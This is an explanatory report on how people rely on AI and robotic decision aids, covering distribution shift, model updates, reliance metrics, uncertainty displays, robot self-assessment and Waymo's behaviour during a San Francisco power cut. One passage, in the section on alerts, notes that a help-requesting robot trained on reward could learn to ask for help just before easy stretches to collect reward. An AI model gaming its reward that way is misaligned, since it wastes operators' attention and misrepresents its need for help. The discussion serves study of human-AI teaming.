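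The two experiments differ on the direction of the change, but neither gives much reason to think that people notice distribution shift unaided. People may instead be following their own confidence. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, found that people who are told nothing about a model's performance rely on it more if it agrees with them on cases they feel sure about. This is a reasonable way to test an unknown adviser, but those cases will often be familiar and easy. People could come to trust a model because it agrees with them about 40-year-old defendants, then extend that trust to its predictions about 19-year-olds.

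### What explanations and practice added

Some participants in Liu and colleagues' experiments received fixed explanations that highlighted in colour the facts or words that mattered most to the prediction. Others could change a defendant's age, race or record, or delete words from a biography, and see how the prediction changed. The researchers hoped making these changes would help people find flaws in the model's reasoning.

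Interactive explanations did not make people more accurate than fixed explanations did, or less likely to agree with wrong predictions. In the release task, the group with interactive explanations throughout agreed with wrong predictions more than any other group. People given interactive explanations took 12 minutes instead of 7. In the two tasks about defendants, they were also more likely to find the help useful, so a designer who relied on user ratings would have chosen the interactive version without improving accuracy.

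A participant in an earlier pilot study said, "I know how it works, but I don't know what I should do." The explanations described how the model used a fact such as age, but users also needed to know whether the model had enough data to use it that way. Someone who moves the age slider from 40 down to 19 sees the prediction change, but cannot see that the training data included no one under 25 unless the designers mark that age on the slider.

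The interactive version may also have drawn participants' attention to the wrong facts. In the release task, participants who used it were more likely to name age and type of offence as important to their decisions, and less likely to name prior convictions, which were among the best predictors. In the reoffending task, they named race and sex more often. Race was statistically related to reoffending in that data, so naming it more often does not prove prejudice, but the effect is worrying in a tool meant to help people question a model.

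In *To Err Is AI!* (2024), an experiment with 234 people, participants practised finding an AI system's faults by debugging it before using its advice. They then relied on it less, but not more appropriately. In *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*, He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023) found that familiar analogies helped people understand a system's accuracy without necessarily improving their reliance or the team's performance. A single accuracy figure might help people decide whether to use an aid at all, but not which piece of advice to reject.

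### Updates that move the errors

A decision aid can also become unfamiliar because its developers change it. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) imagine a doctor whose software predicts with 95% accuracy which patients will be readmitted to hospital. After a year, she has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate but makes mistakes on elderly patients.

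In a hypothetical example, a doctor uses a decision aid for 1,000 patients, 200 of them elderly. The old version makes 50 errors, all on younger patients, so she accepts its advice for the elderly and checks every other case herself. If her checks catch every error, the team makes no wrong decisions. The new version makes only 20 errors, but all of them are on elderly patients, whose cases she still doesn't check. The team now makes 20 wrong decisions, even though the software makes fewer errors than before.

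Bansal and colleagues measure this kind of disruption with a compatibility score:

compatibility = (cases that both versions get right) / (cases that the old version got right)

A score of 1 means the update introduced no new errors. In the example, the old version was right in 950 cases and the new one is right in 930 of those, which gives a score of 0.98. Despite this high score, the update caused 20 wrong decisions. The score counts all cases equally, including those of younger patients, which the doctor checks anyway. For the elderly patients alone, where her trust matters, the score is 180/200, or 0.90.

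The researchers make the same distinction in their definitions. A globally compatible update adds no new errors anywhere, while a locally compatible one adds none where a particular user had learned to trust the system. Local compatibility fits the problem better, but developers would have to know what each user believes. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) describes an attempt to tailor updates to individual users. In the best case, this tailoring improved the trade-off between compatibility and accuracy by 12.7% on average, but results varied so much between users that the average doesn't reliably predict how much one person would gain.

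Bansal and colleagues tested whether people suffer from incompatible updates by having crowdworkers play a game with an AI partner called Marvin, which labelled objects as defective or not. Accepting a correct label earned 4 cents and accepting a wrong one cost 16. Players could also have the correct answer computed, which earned nothing. Marvin was right 80% of the time at first, so accepting every label earned nothing on average. To make money, players had to learn where Marvin made mistakes, for example on blue squares.

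The accuracy of Marvin, the decision aid, rose to 85% in an update halfway through the 150 objects. Teams did better if the update added no new errors, but if the updated Marvin made errors on objects it would previously have judged correctly, they did worse than teams whose Marvin never improved.

A player who knows exactly where the old Marvin errs accepts its label on the other 80% of objects and earns an average of 3.2 cents per object. In the worst case, all the new errors fall among the objects this player trusts. A player who doesn't adjust then accepts correct labels on 65% of objects and wrong ones on 15%, and earns 0.65 × 4 − 0.15 × 16, or 0.2 cents per object. Once the player learns the new pattern, earnings rise to 3.4 cents, so the harm is temporary if people can learn quickly.

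Players in the game could tell whether a prediction had been right because they saw the result after every object. A doctor would wait weeks to find out whether a patient came back, and if she enrolled the patient in a programme that prevents readmissions, she might never learn whether the prediction had been right. Real users could therefore take much longer to recover than the players did. But a doctor might use her medical knowledge to notice an implausible recommendation, whereas the researchers generated the game's correct answers at random so that no player could become an expert.

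Bansal and colleagues then measured compatibility on real data about reoffending, credit risk and deaths in hospital. They trained one model on 200 examples and its replacement on 5,000, using two common methods. The replacements performed better every time, but compatibility was only 0.40 to 0.76. The increase in training data was large, so a routine update might well be less disruptive.

The researchers measured performance by how well a model ranked patients by risk, not by how often its recommendations were right. At the lowest compatibility score, 0.40, the new model gets 60% of the old one's correct cases wrong. If the old model was right for more than about 62% of patients, the new one must have been right for fewer, despite ranking them better. The new model would then be a worse adviser for everybody, not only for people used to the old version.

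As a remedy, the researchers propose changing how developers train the new version. Training normally minimises a penalty for errors that takes no account of earlier versions. They add an extra penalty for errors on cases that the old version got right:

total penalty = ordinary penalty + λ × (penalty on cases the old version got right)

With λ = 1, a new error carries twice the penalty of an equally bad error on a case that the old version also got wrong. In tests of the method, developers could gain some compatibility with little loss of performance, but high compatibility required a larger loss. The method also provides no warning about the errors that remain, so the doctor would still benefit from a note saying that the new version is less reliable for elderly patients.

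### Measuring appropriate reliance

Agreement with a model is an ambiguous measure, as the participants who never saw its predictions show. Two people can agree with the same advice when one has followed it and the other would have given that answer anyway. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, avoid this problem by having people answer before they see the advice and again afterwards. They then look only at cases where the advice could have helped or harmed:

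relative AI reliance = (cases where the person switches to correct advice) / (cases where the person began wrong and the advice was right)

relative self-reliance = (cases where the person keeps a correct answer) / (cases where the person began right and the advice was wrong)

Suppose someone begins with a wrong answer in 40 cases where the advice is right, and adopts the advice in 30 of them. Their relative AI reliance is 30/40, or 0.75. In 20 other cases, they begin with the right answer and receive wrong advice, but keep their answer in only 8, so their relative self-reliance is 8/20, or 0.40. They usually adopt correct advice but are poor at resisting wrong advice. They get 38 of the 60 cases right, two fewer than if they had always followed the advice.

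The two measures can distinguish better judgement from a general loss of trust. Here are two ways in which a warning might change this person's behaviour, again with invented numbers:

| | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance | Correct out of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 0.75 | 0.40 | 38 |
| Warning halves all switching | 0.375 | 0.70 | 29 |
| Warning raises doubts only about wrong advice | 0.75 | 0.80 | 46 |

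Both warnings reduce overreliance, but the first leaves the person with nine fewer correct answers than before. Both would look successful in a study that measured only how often people follow wrong advice.

Distribution shift can also worsen a person's results without changing either ratio. Suppose the same person meets unfamiliar cases in which the advice is wrong 40 times and right 20 times. At the original ratios, they adopt correct advice in 15 cases and keep a correct answer in 16, so they get 31 of the 60 right. They would have got 40 right by ignoring the advice. Researchers should therefore report both ratios and how often the advice was wrong, separately for familiar and unfamiliar cases.

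Asking people for a first answer makes them think about the case before the advice can influence them. Most users see the advice immediately, so they might resist it less than the ratio indicates.

### When stated uncertainty improves decisions

Many designers try to prevent overreliance by showing how confident the model is. To see when this works, suppose an aid is right in 80 of 100 cases and a person working alone is right in 60% of any group of cases. The person follows the aid when its confidence is high and decides alone when it is low.

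| Confidence shown | Correct out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 80% every time | 80 |
| 95% in 70 cases and 45% in 30, both accurate | 84.5 |
| The same two figures, but unrelated to the aid's errors | 74 |

Showing 80% every time is perfectly calibrated, because the aid is right 80% of the time, but it doesn't help the person decide when to follow the aid. Accurate figures that vary by case do help, because they identify the 30 doubtful cases, in which the person outperforms the aid. If the figures are unrelated to the aid's errors, the person overrides good advice and does worse than with no display.

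A display therefore improves decisions when it shows lower confidence in cases where the model is more likely to be wrong, and when the person has a better option in those cases. Distribution shift threatens both conditions because a model may be overconfident about unfamiliar cases, and people may find those cases hard too, as they did with the younger defendants. In experiments with classifiers of different accuracy, displaying confidence improved joint accuracy when the classifier was better than the average person and reduced it when the classifier was worse. A shift can lower a classifier's accuracy from above the average person's to below it.

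In an experiment with 703 people, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) found that people gained more from AI advice when the model's confidence was better aligned with their confidence in their own predictions. A confidence figure that is correct on average can still be hard to use if it conflicts with what the person knows about the case in ways they can't interpret.

Language models add a further difficulty because users usually have to infer the models' confidence from their wording. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared models' internal confidence with people's confidence in the models' answers to multiple-choice and short-answer questions. With the models' usual explanations, people overestimated the answers' accuracy. Longer explanations raised people's confidence even when the answers were no more accurate.

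The researchers then rewrote the explanations so that the wording matched the model's internal confidence. People's confidence moved closer to the model's, and they became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The second improvement matters more, because making every answer sound doubtful could also reduce overconfidence. Still, the experiments measured people's confidence in the answers, not how they would act on them. The rewriting also depends on the model's internal confidence being informative, which it may not be for questions unlike those the model has learned from.

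*"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to testing decisions. In the study, 404 people answered medical questions, some with the help of a fictional AI search engine. When the engine expressed uncertainty in the first person, as in the title, people trusted it less and agreed with it less often, but gave more accurate answers. Impersonal wording such as "It's not clear, but..." had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. Accuracy seems to have improved because people followed fewer wrong answers, though they still followed some.

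Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu (2024) review such research and conclude that first-person expressions of uncertainty, self-critiques by the AI, and explanations that make answers easier to verify can all reduce overreliance on generative AI. But they caution that these strategies can also increase it. This might happen, for example, if users who have seen a model hedge come to treat its unhedged answers as safe. If the model hedges on difficult familiar questions but not on unfamiliar ones, that inference will mislead users where they most need help.

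Hedging works best when the user can check the answer. A person who reads "I'm not sure" beside a drug dose can look the dose up, even if they know little about medicine. Someone without the time or a source to check it can only follow the answer or guess. Bainbridge's point about lost practice also applies to decision aids. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI* (2025) lists the loss of diagnostic skill among the long-term risks of doctors' overreliance on language models.

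### Checking the case before showing the advice

Software can easily detect some unfamiliar cases without estimating confidence. The release model's developers knew that its training data included nobody under 25, so the screen could show when a defendant is younger than anyone in that data. Neither the coloured highlights nor the slider gave the user this information. Such a check works only if someone knows which differences matter, and it would miss the X-ray scanner unless the hospital recorded which machine took each image.

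The supplement on dataset shift in clinics recommends that hospitals look for changes upstream of the model, such as new scanners, and give frontline staff a way to report concerns. A radiologist reading the model's output may never hear about a new scanner, even though the technician who installed it knew from the first day.

A warning that a case is unfamiliar should come with a better alternative than the user's unaided guess. People working alone were right about only 56% of the younger defendants in the release task. Participants in the pilot study felt that crucial information about the defendants was missing, so finding out about the defendant's circumstances would probably help more in such cases than replacing the model's guess with a person's. An autonomous agent needs a similar plan for cases outside its training, and may have to estimate its own chance of completing the task before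 it starts.

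## Machines that ask people for help

Competence self-assessment is a machine's estimate of how likely it is to succeed at its current task. With a good estimate, the machine could ask a person to step in before it fails. This would spare people some of the guesswork in the earlier cases, where a driver or a court had to judge from past performance whether conditions suited the machine. But the estimate has to stay accurate in novel conditions, and someone has to be available to respond.

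### How a robot estimates its chances

Nicholas Conlon, Nisar Ahmed and Daniel Szafir have developed one such method and tried it with people and on a real robot. It needs a world model, which is a simulation of the robot and its surroundings. As Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2024), in *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment*, describe it, the estimate takes five steps:

1. The operator sets the worst outcome they would accept, such as reaching the goal in 60 seconds.
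2. The robot simulates the task several times in its world model.
3. It compares the outcome of each simulated run with the operator's limit.
4. It weighs the runs that beat the limit against those that missed it, counting large margins more heavily.
5. It converts the result into a score and reports a phrase, from "very bad confidence" to "very good confidence".

The fourth step uses a ratio, in which both averages cover all the runs:

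ratio = (average margin by which runs beat the limit) / (average margin by which runs miss the limit)

Suppose that eight of ten simulated runs take 50 seconds and two take 80. With a limit of 60 seconds, the fast runs finish 10 seconds early, so the numerator of the ratio is 0.8 × 10, or 8. The slow runs finish 20 seconds late, so the denominator is 0.2 × 20, or 4. The ratio is 2, and anything above 1 should count as more confident than not. (The published formula adds a small constant to each margin, which doesn't change the conclusion.) If the two slow runs took 110 seconds instead, the ratio would fall to 8/10, although 80% of the runs would still finish in time. An operator who reads the score as the probability of success will therefore sometimes be misled.

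The formula printed for the fifth step must contain a mistake. It can't produce a score below 0.5, but the robot reported "very bad confidence" in the researchers' demonstrations, which requires a score below 0.25.

### Whether people followed the robot's reports

In *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022) tested an earlier version on 155 people recruited online. Each participant had to get a simulated robot across a grid and could switch at any time between driving it and letting it drive itself. Driving into a crater ended the task, and debris could push a self-driving robot into a neighbouring square. The map showed only explored areas and obstacles near the robot, so a report based on 100 simulations of the whole course gave participants information that wasn't on the screen.

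The researchers randomly assigned each participant a robot that drove well or one that picked its moves at random half the time. They also assigned each participant either informed reports, which came from the simulations, or phrases chosen at random. Every participant completed some tasks with no report.

| Outcome | Good driver, compared with erratic driver | Informed reports, compared with none |
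|---|---|---|
| Failed tasks | Fewer (p < .0001) | Fewer (p < .0001) |
| Trust in the robot's reliability | Higher (p < .0001) | No significant difference (p = .254) |
| Trust in the robot's capability | Higher (p < .0001) | No significant difference (p = .061) |

Informed reports reduced failures, but participants also aborted more tasks when they saw a report. The pay scheme may explain this. Participants began each task with 5 points and lost all of them if they failed, 3 if they aborted, and 0.1 for each move they made by hand. They would lose about 3 points by driving the robot by hand across the full width of the grid, the same as for aborting. Participants may therefore have aborted some of the tasks they would otherwise have failed, rather than completing them. Aborting is still better than failing if the robot is expensive, but it doesn't help someone who is waiting for the cargo.

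The effect on failures also looks smaller than the researchers suggest. They call it moderate and report an effect size of 0.22, but the usual formula gives about 0.15 from their published test result. Their tests treat all tasks as independent, although each person completed about eight, so the p-values are probably too low.

*‘I’m Confident This Will End Poorly’* (2022), another paper by the same three researchers, claims that communicating the robot's self-assessment increased trust. The project's web page, *Evaluating the impacts of a priori robot competency assessments on human decision-making*, shows that both papers come from the same 155-person study, so this one isn't separate confirmation. The robot's driving affected trust far more than its reports did.

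To measure reliance, the researchers compared how many moves the robot and the person made:

control proportion = (robot's moves − person's moves) / (all moves)

If the robot makes 15 moves and the person makes 5, the control proportion is 0.5. Participants did more of the driving when the report was "bad" or "very bad" than when it was "fair" or better. They used the reports to decide when to rely on the robot, even though the reports had hardly changed their stated trust. This fits Lee and See's distinction between trust and reliance.

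Conlon and colleagues also saw that participants tended to follow the reports regardless of accuracy. This is a serious weakness but an understandable one, since someone who takes over after a warning never finds out whether the robot would have failed. A self-assessment that makes the robot look worse than it is can therefore go uncorrected for a long time.

Even the informed reports may have been wrong for the erratic robots. As the paper describes the method, the robot simulated its normal driving policy, but an erratic robot followed that policy only half the time. Its reports would then have overstated how well it drove.

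### Reassessing during the task

An estimate made before setting off goes stale if debris falls across the route. In *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents* (2023), Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir therefore had the robot reassess itself when its observations departed from its predictions:

1. Before starting, the robot simulates the task, stores what it expects to observe at each moment, and reports its confidence.
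2. During the task, it compares each new observation with the stored prediction.
3. It calculates a surprise index for each feature that its designers chose to monitor, and takes the lowest.
4. If this falls below a threshold, it simulates the rest of the task from its current position, stores the new predictions, and reports its new confidence.
5. Otherwise it carries on.

The surprise index is the probability, according to the world model, of a result less likely than the one observed, so a low value means a big surprise. Suppose the model predicts that the robot will be 10 metres along its path, with a standard deviation of 1 metre. If the robot is at 9 metres, the index is 0.32. If it is at 8 metres, the index is 0.046, which is just low enough to trigger a reassessment at a threshold of 0.05.

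The researchers first tested this in a simulation without human participants, with 100 deliveries per condition. The robot chose one of three destinations and could switch to another after a reassessment. When the obstacles moved partway through, robots that reassessed themselves made significantly more deliveries than robots that assessed themselves only at the start. The two did equally well when the obstacles stayed put.

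The 2024 paper moved to a real wheeled robot as well as a more detailed simulation. The rough ground was a patch of sandbags in the live version, and a large cardboard box blocked the path. Each figure is the average index over 20 runs:

| What the world model contains | Simulation | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| The rough ground | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| No rough ground, although the robot drives over some | 0.16 | 0.60 |
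| No obstacle, although one blocks the path | 0.08 | 0.26 |

The index clearly distinguished expected from unexpected conditions, though less sharply on the real robot. Checking it took 0.003 seconds, while a full reassessment took 46 seconds on average. The task allowed 60 seconds of driving, not counting assessment time. Faster computers would help, but for now designers have to choose how often the robot stops to reassess. Conlon and colleagues suggest a sensitive threshold for a rover on Mars and a less sensitive one for a food delivery robot in San Francisco, where needless reassessments would cause delays.

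The same paper ends with ten demonstrations in which Conlon acted as the supervisor. Each time, a box blocked the robot, the robot reported "very bad confidence", and Conlon drove it around the box. The robot then reported "very good confidence" and finished by itself. The demonstrations show that the parts work together, but they provide little evidence about whether the reports help ordinary operators, because the supervisor had designed the system and a robot stopped in front of a box looks stuck on video even without a report.

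Another of the group's project pages, *Evaluating a Competency-Aware Robot for an Autonomous Exploration Mission*, describes a later 21-person study of whether updated reports help people divide their attention between a live robot and other work, but gives no results. In *Competency-Aware Collaborative Robotic Surface Exploration*, Conlon, Sawicki and colleagues (2025) applied the idea at the Mars Desert Research Station.

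### Changes that the estimate misses

A robot can use surprise to detect that its world model is wrong, but not to identify the error. In one of the 2024 conditions, the robot drove over rough ground that it could not sense and that was missing from its model. The surprise index fell, as it should. But if the robot had rerun its simulations, they would have shown smooth ground ahead, and it could have reported high confidence while struggling to move.

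The researchers avoided this problem when they tested the whole algorithm by giving the simulated robot a sensor that could detect the rough ground and add it to the model. On the real robot, printed tags identified the obstacles. Outside the laboratory, the robot would have to recognise them itself. Conlon and colleagues give the example of a concrete block and a cardboard box of the same size. The robot can easily drive over only one of them.

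A robot that checks its observations against its predictions can still miss some changes. The robot in the 2024 experiments monitored only its position, so if it had been carrying medicine, it would not have detected a cooling failure. In the simulations that compared thresholds, the researchers also set a minimum spread of one metre for the model's predictions to prevent overconfidence. At a threshold of 0.1, the robot would then have to be about 1.6 metres off course before it reassessed, in a space only 4 metres wide. A smaller spread would catch more problems but also cause more false alarms.

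An operator should therefore see the surprise index as well as the confidence report, as the supervisor did in the demonstrations. When confidence and surprise are both high, the confidence estimate is doubtful. In that case, a report of "very good confidence" would be falsely reassuring on its own, like a language model's unhedged answer to a question outside its knowledge. *Improving Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment via Meta-Assessment* (Cao, Crandall and Goodrich, 2023) proposes a second assessment that judges whether the first is correct. This could catch some bad estimates, but it also has to work in conditions that its designers did not foresee.

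The estimate can also go wrong when the operator's goal changes but the robot's surroundings do not. In the earlier example, eight simulated runs took 50 seconds and two took 80, which gave a ratio of 2 for a 60-second limit. If the operator now needs the robot to arrive within 45 seconds, every run misses the limit and the ratio drops to zero. Israelsen and Ahmed (2024) make the general point in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* that the same predicted outcomes give lower confidence when the required standard rises. But a robot that still has the old limit will keep reporting good confidence, and because everything goes as predicted, nothing prompts it to reassess.

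In the 2024 interface, the supervisor could change the limit and request a new report. That works if the supervisor remembers to do it and the new goal only changes the target value for the same outcome. If a rescue team's priority shifts from speed to not disturbing rubble with survivors underneath, changing the number of seconds won't capture the new goal. The framework behind the method includes a separate check on whether the robot has interpreted its task correctly, but in 2024 the researchers had not fully implemented it. The robot could ask the supervisor, as software agents ask their users clarifying questions, but it would first need some sign that the goal has changed.

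### When an alert is worth having

Suppose that an agent alerts a person whenever it judges a case to be novel. The earlier invented example can show how accurate the alerts need to be. In that example, the agent succeeds in 98% of routine cases and 60% of novel ones, the person succeeds in 85% of both, and 5% of cases are novel. The detection rate, h, is the share of novel cases that set off an alert, and the false-alarm rate, f, is the share of routine cases that do. Assume that the person takes over at every alert and that this has no other drawbacks.

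As before, a needed takeover gains 25 percentage points and a needless one loses 13. Compared with letting the agent handle everything, the alerts therefore change the overall success rate by:

0.05 × h × 25 − 0.95 × f × 13 = 1.25h − 12.35f percentage points

The alerts are worthwhile only if this is positive, so f must be less than (1.25/12.35)h, or about 0.10h. If the agent detects 80% of novel cases, it must raise false alarms in less than about 8% of routine ones.

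| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Overall success | Share of alerts that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alerts | No alerts | 96.1% | – |
| 80% | 2% | 96.9% | 32% |
| 80% | 8% | 96.1% | 66% |
| 80% | 20% | 94.6% | 83% |

With a false-alarm rate of 8%, about two-thirds of the alerts would be false, because routine cases are so common. In other words, the person should take over only if the chance that the current case is novel is above 13/38, or about 34%.

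If errors in novel cases do ten times as much harm as errors in routine ones, the limit on f rises tenfold to about 1.01h. With a detection rate of 80%, the alerts are better than leaving everything to the agent as long as the false alarm rate is below about 81%.

An 81% false-alarm rate still isn't acceptable. Such an alert would go off about equally often in routine and novel cases, so it would carry no information. It breaks even only because a person handling every case would do about as well as the agent. If each novel error counts as ten, the agent working alone loses 21.9 points per 100 cases and the person working alone loses 21.75. An alert with 80% detection and 8% false alarms reduces the loss to 12.9. An alert should be compared with the better of these two simple policies, because a high tolerance for false alarms can just mean that the agent shouldn't be working alone.

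The assumption that takeovers have no other downsides is generous. In the second row of the table, about 6 of every 100 cases trigger alerts, which prevent 0.75 failures. If answering alerts distracts the person enough to cause one failure elsewhere for every eight alerts, the benefit disappears. If lost practice lowers the person's success rate in novel cases from 85% to 70%, the alerts are worthwhile only if false alarms occur in no more than about 3% of routine cases.

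The calculation also assumes that a person's help is equally good in every novel case. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption. It studies a robot that explores tunnels, which a remote operator can help by marking a point for it to drive to. Many robots ask for help by a fixed rule, such as whenever they have barely moved for 12 seconds. The researchers instead trained a policy on records of 134 simulated missions to predict how well the robot would get on alone and how much progress it would make with help. The policy learned to ask when help was likely to be useful. They report that, in simulation and in a study with a physical robot, it made exploration more efficient, reduced unnecessary alerts and supported novices better, without making experts perform worse.

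The policy earns a large reward for an alert if someone helps and the robot then explores new ground, even if the robot would have got there alone. The robot could therefore learn to ask for help just before easy stretches. The results suggest that this wasn't a big problem in these missions, but a designer who copies the method should compare progress with and without help in similar places.

### One supervisor and many robots

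A person can help one robot properly only if the others don't need help at the same time. *Flexible Supervised Autonomy for Exploration in Subterranean Environments* (2023) describes a team in an underground robotics competition that had a single supervisor for its robots. When one robot couldn't plan a route through dense fog, the supervisor used its camera to steer it through. The robot then explored several new areas by itself and reported six more of the objects it was looking for. The supervisor had time to steer it only because the other robots were working unsupervised. The team recognised that a larger fleet might explore faster but leave the supervisor less able to deal with trouble on any one robot.

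Companies that run driverless taxis depend on this kind of sharing. Waymo has staff who answer questions from its cars when they are unsure about a situation. At a hearing in San Francisco, the company said that about 70 people were available at any time to help its global fleet, according to CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions*. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) reports that the fleet had more than 2,500 vehicles, or about 36 for each helper. That can work well if cars get into difficulty at different times and for different reasons.

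### Waymo's taxis in the San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there, according to Fortune (2025). Traffic lights went dark across the city. Some Waymo cars stopped in front of junctions with their hazard lights flashing. Others stopped in the middle, and other drivers had to swerve around them.

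Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), published three days later, explains that the cars' software treats dark signals as four-way stops but may ask a person for confirmation. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. But the requests came in a "concentrated spike", which created a backlog, and some cars waited so long for an answer that they added to the congestion.

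Waymo had introduced these checks early on out of caution, and they had worked during smaller power cuts. So the company had itself come to depend on a procedure because it routinely worked. Smaller power cuts could show that the cars sent sensible requests and that helpers answered them well, but not how long answers would take when hundreds of cars sent requests at once.

City officials had trouble reaching Waymo that evening. Mass Transit's *CA: Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis* (2026) gives a timeline from the mayor's text messages to Waymo's chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana. At 4 p.m. Waymo was still telling reporters that it was serving the city. At 5:46 p.m. the mayor wrote that one of its cars was blocking a fire engine headed to an active fire. Waymo paused the service at 6 p.m., but Mawakana didn't confirm to him in writing that the reported locations were clear until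 8:24 p.m. At the later hearing, the company took responsibility for these gaps in communication.

The hearing also covered 63 reported cases of cars stopped in intersections. That is less than 1% of 7,000 crossings, but the two counts aren't directly comparable. People may not have reported every stopped car, and a car that waited ten minutes before driving on may still count as a successful crossing. An average across the evening is also a poor measure of harm, because one car stopped in front of a fire engine can matter more than thousands of smooth crossings.

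Accounts differ on why the cars stopped. CBS News reports that the mobile network failed and cars lost contact with their base, while Waymo's post mentions only the backlog. Each explanation may be true of some cars. The cause affects the remedy, because extra helpers can't assist a car that can't reach them. Billy Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, told CBS that the cars could have pulled over without a mobile connection but that regulators required a connection.

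### Why requests pile up when a whole fleet meets the same condition

Waymo's post doesn't give the number of requests or the waiting times, but invented figures can show how a backlog forms. Suppose 70 helpers each take a minute to answer a request, so together they can answer 70 a minute. In normal conditions, each of 2,500 cars asks for help an average of once per hour of driving, which produces about 42 requests a minute. Because the cars run into trouble independently, the number rarely gets close to 70, and nearly every car reaches a helper immediately.

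Now the power fails in a city with 800 of these cars. (Waymo had more than 800 in the Bay Area, according to Jacobs's *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*.) Each car there requests help after every ten minutes of driving, while cars elsewhere request it as often as before. Requests jump to more than 100 a minute and the queue grows. It eventually levels off, but only because waiting cars don't reach any more dark signals. By then each car waits nearly seven minutes for an answer, and about 350 of the 800 are standing still at any moment. Cars in cities with working lights wait just as long if they share the same helpers.

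In this example, the cars request help six times as often, but waiting times go from almost nothing to seven minutes. A company that plans its staffing from average demand would have no warning of this. Hiring many more helpers would prevent the queue, but most of them would have nothing to do on a normal day. Halving the requests from the affected city would also prevent the queue, because total demand would fall back below 70 a minute.

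Isolated and fleet-wide requests also need different kinds of decisions. A helper has to look at the specific junction when one car meets a dark signal, but if hundreds of cars meet dark signals within an hour, most need the same instruction, and a supervisor who knows about the power cut could give it once for the whole area. A mistake in that instruction would affect every car that received it, so it might be safer to tell cars to treat dark signals as four-way stops unless they detect something else unusual, such as a police officer directing traffic.

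Some stopped robotaxis were also blocking other robotaxis, according to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. Helpers may then need to move certain cars first, which is difficult if the system presents each car as a separate problem.

The alert calculation assumes that a person takes over at once and that a waiting agent does no harm. But a car stopped in a junction causes trouble while it waits. A request for help therefore needs a time limit and a safe fallback, such as pulling over if nobody answers within 30 seconds. Ideally, the car should ask before it enters the junction, while pulling over is still easy.

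### What Waymo changed and what has happened since

Waymo resumed its service the day after the power cut. It announced software updates that give cars information about regional outages so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively", which should reduce the number of requests. It also promised to revise its emergency procedures and update its training for first responders, more than 25,000 of whom it had already trained. The software updates are a sensible response to the backlog the company described, but they would do less for cars that had lost their connection, unless those cars can also receive the information beforehand or recognise a power cut by themselves.

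Fewer requests also mean fewer chances for a person to catch a mistake. If most of the confirmations were unnecessary, as the company suggests, removing them adds little risk. Checking this would require the share of requests in which the helper disagreed with the car's plan. Waymo has the data to calculate that share but left it out of its post.

Outside experts wanted more than a software update. Philip Koopman, a computer engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, argued regulators should require proof that robotaxis can cope with an earthquake. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, called for federal rules on remote operations, including backup staff for catastrophic failures. California's two robotaxi regulators said they were looking into the incident, and one, the Department of Motor Vehicles, was already drafting rules for remote drivers, Cyprus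 Mail reports.

Other conditions have since affected many Waymo cars at once. On 4 July 2026, heavy traffic after a fireworks display stranded dozens in San Francisco's Presidio, and some ran out of power and needed towing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). Nobody was injured, though one car with passengers drove over a lit firework. In November 2026, several cars stalled when heavy rain flooded the city's streets up to three feet deep in places, according to a local news report relayed in Slashdot's *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded* (2026).

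Dark traffic signals didn't cause either incident, so neither tests the new software for power cuts. But the incidents suggest that fixing one fleet-wide condition at a time won't be enough. A car that has information about a power cut still has to deal with the next flood, and a helper in a call centre can't tow a car with an empty battery. An earthquake could cause dark signals, blocked roads and a mobile network failure at the same time, so what a car does when its request for help gets no answer probably deserves as much testing as the request itself.

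## Repairing or lowering trust after a failure

After a machine fails, the people who work with it must decide how much to rely on it next time. Its designers can try to influence that decision through trust repair, which aims to raise trust after a failure, such as with an apology, or through trust dampening, which aims to lower trust that is too high, such as with a warning that the machine may not cope with the next task. Researchers have mostly studied repair, although people facing a novel condition often need a warning more.

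### Goodwill over a long working relationship

de Visser, Peeters and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Theory of Longitudinal Trust Calibration in Human–Robot Teams*, took both ideas from John Gottman's research on how couples repair trust that is too low and dampen trust that is too high. Their theory centres on relationship equity, a running balance of goodwill between two teammates. Helpful acts add to the balance and harmful ones reduce it. A partner with a large balance can get away with a failure that would badly damage a relationship already in the red.

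When the balance is low, teammates make explicit agreements, such as how closely to check each other's work. As it rises, de Visser and colleagues expect them to need fewer of these agreements and to cooperate more informally.

People may well let past successes offset a failure, but this is risky in novel conditions. Suppose each success adds one point of goodwill and each failure removes 20. A robot that has succeeded 200 times in clear weather and then fails in its first fog still has 180 points, so its crew forgives it and keeps checking it lightly. Goodwill earned in clear weather has offset a failure in fog, much as a single success record hides poor performance in rare conditions. The theory allows trust to vary from task to task, but it uses a single balance of goodwill to influence that trust.

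To choose between repair and dampening, an agent has to predict when it is about to disappoint its teammates. There are four possibilities:

| | The agent fails its teammates | It does not |
|---|---|---|
| It expected to | It warns them beforehand and refers back to the warning | The warning was unnecessary, and repeated ones may lower trust too far |
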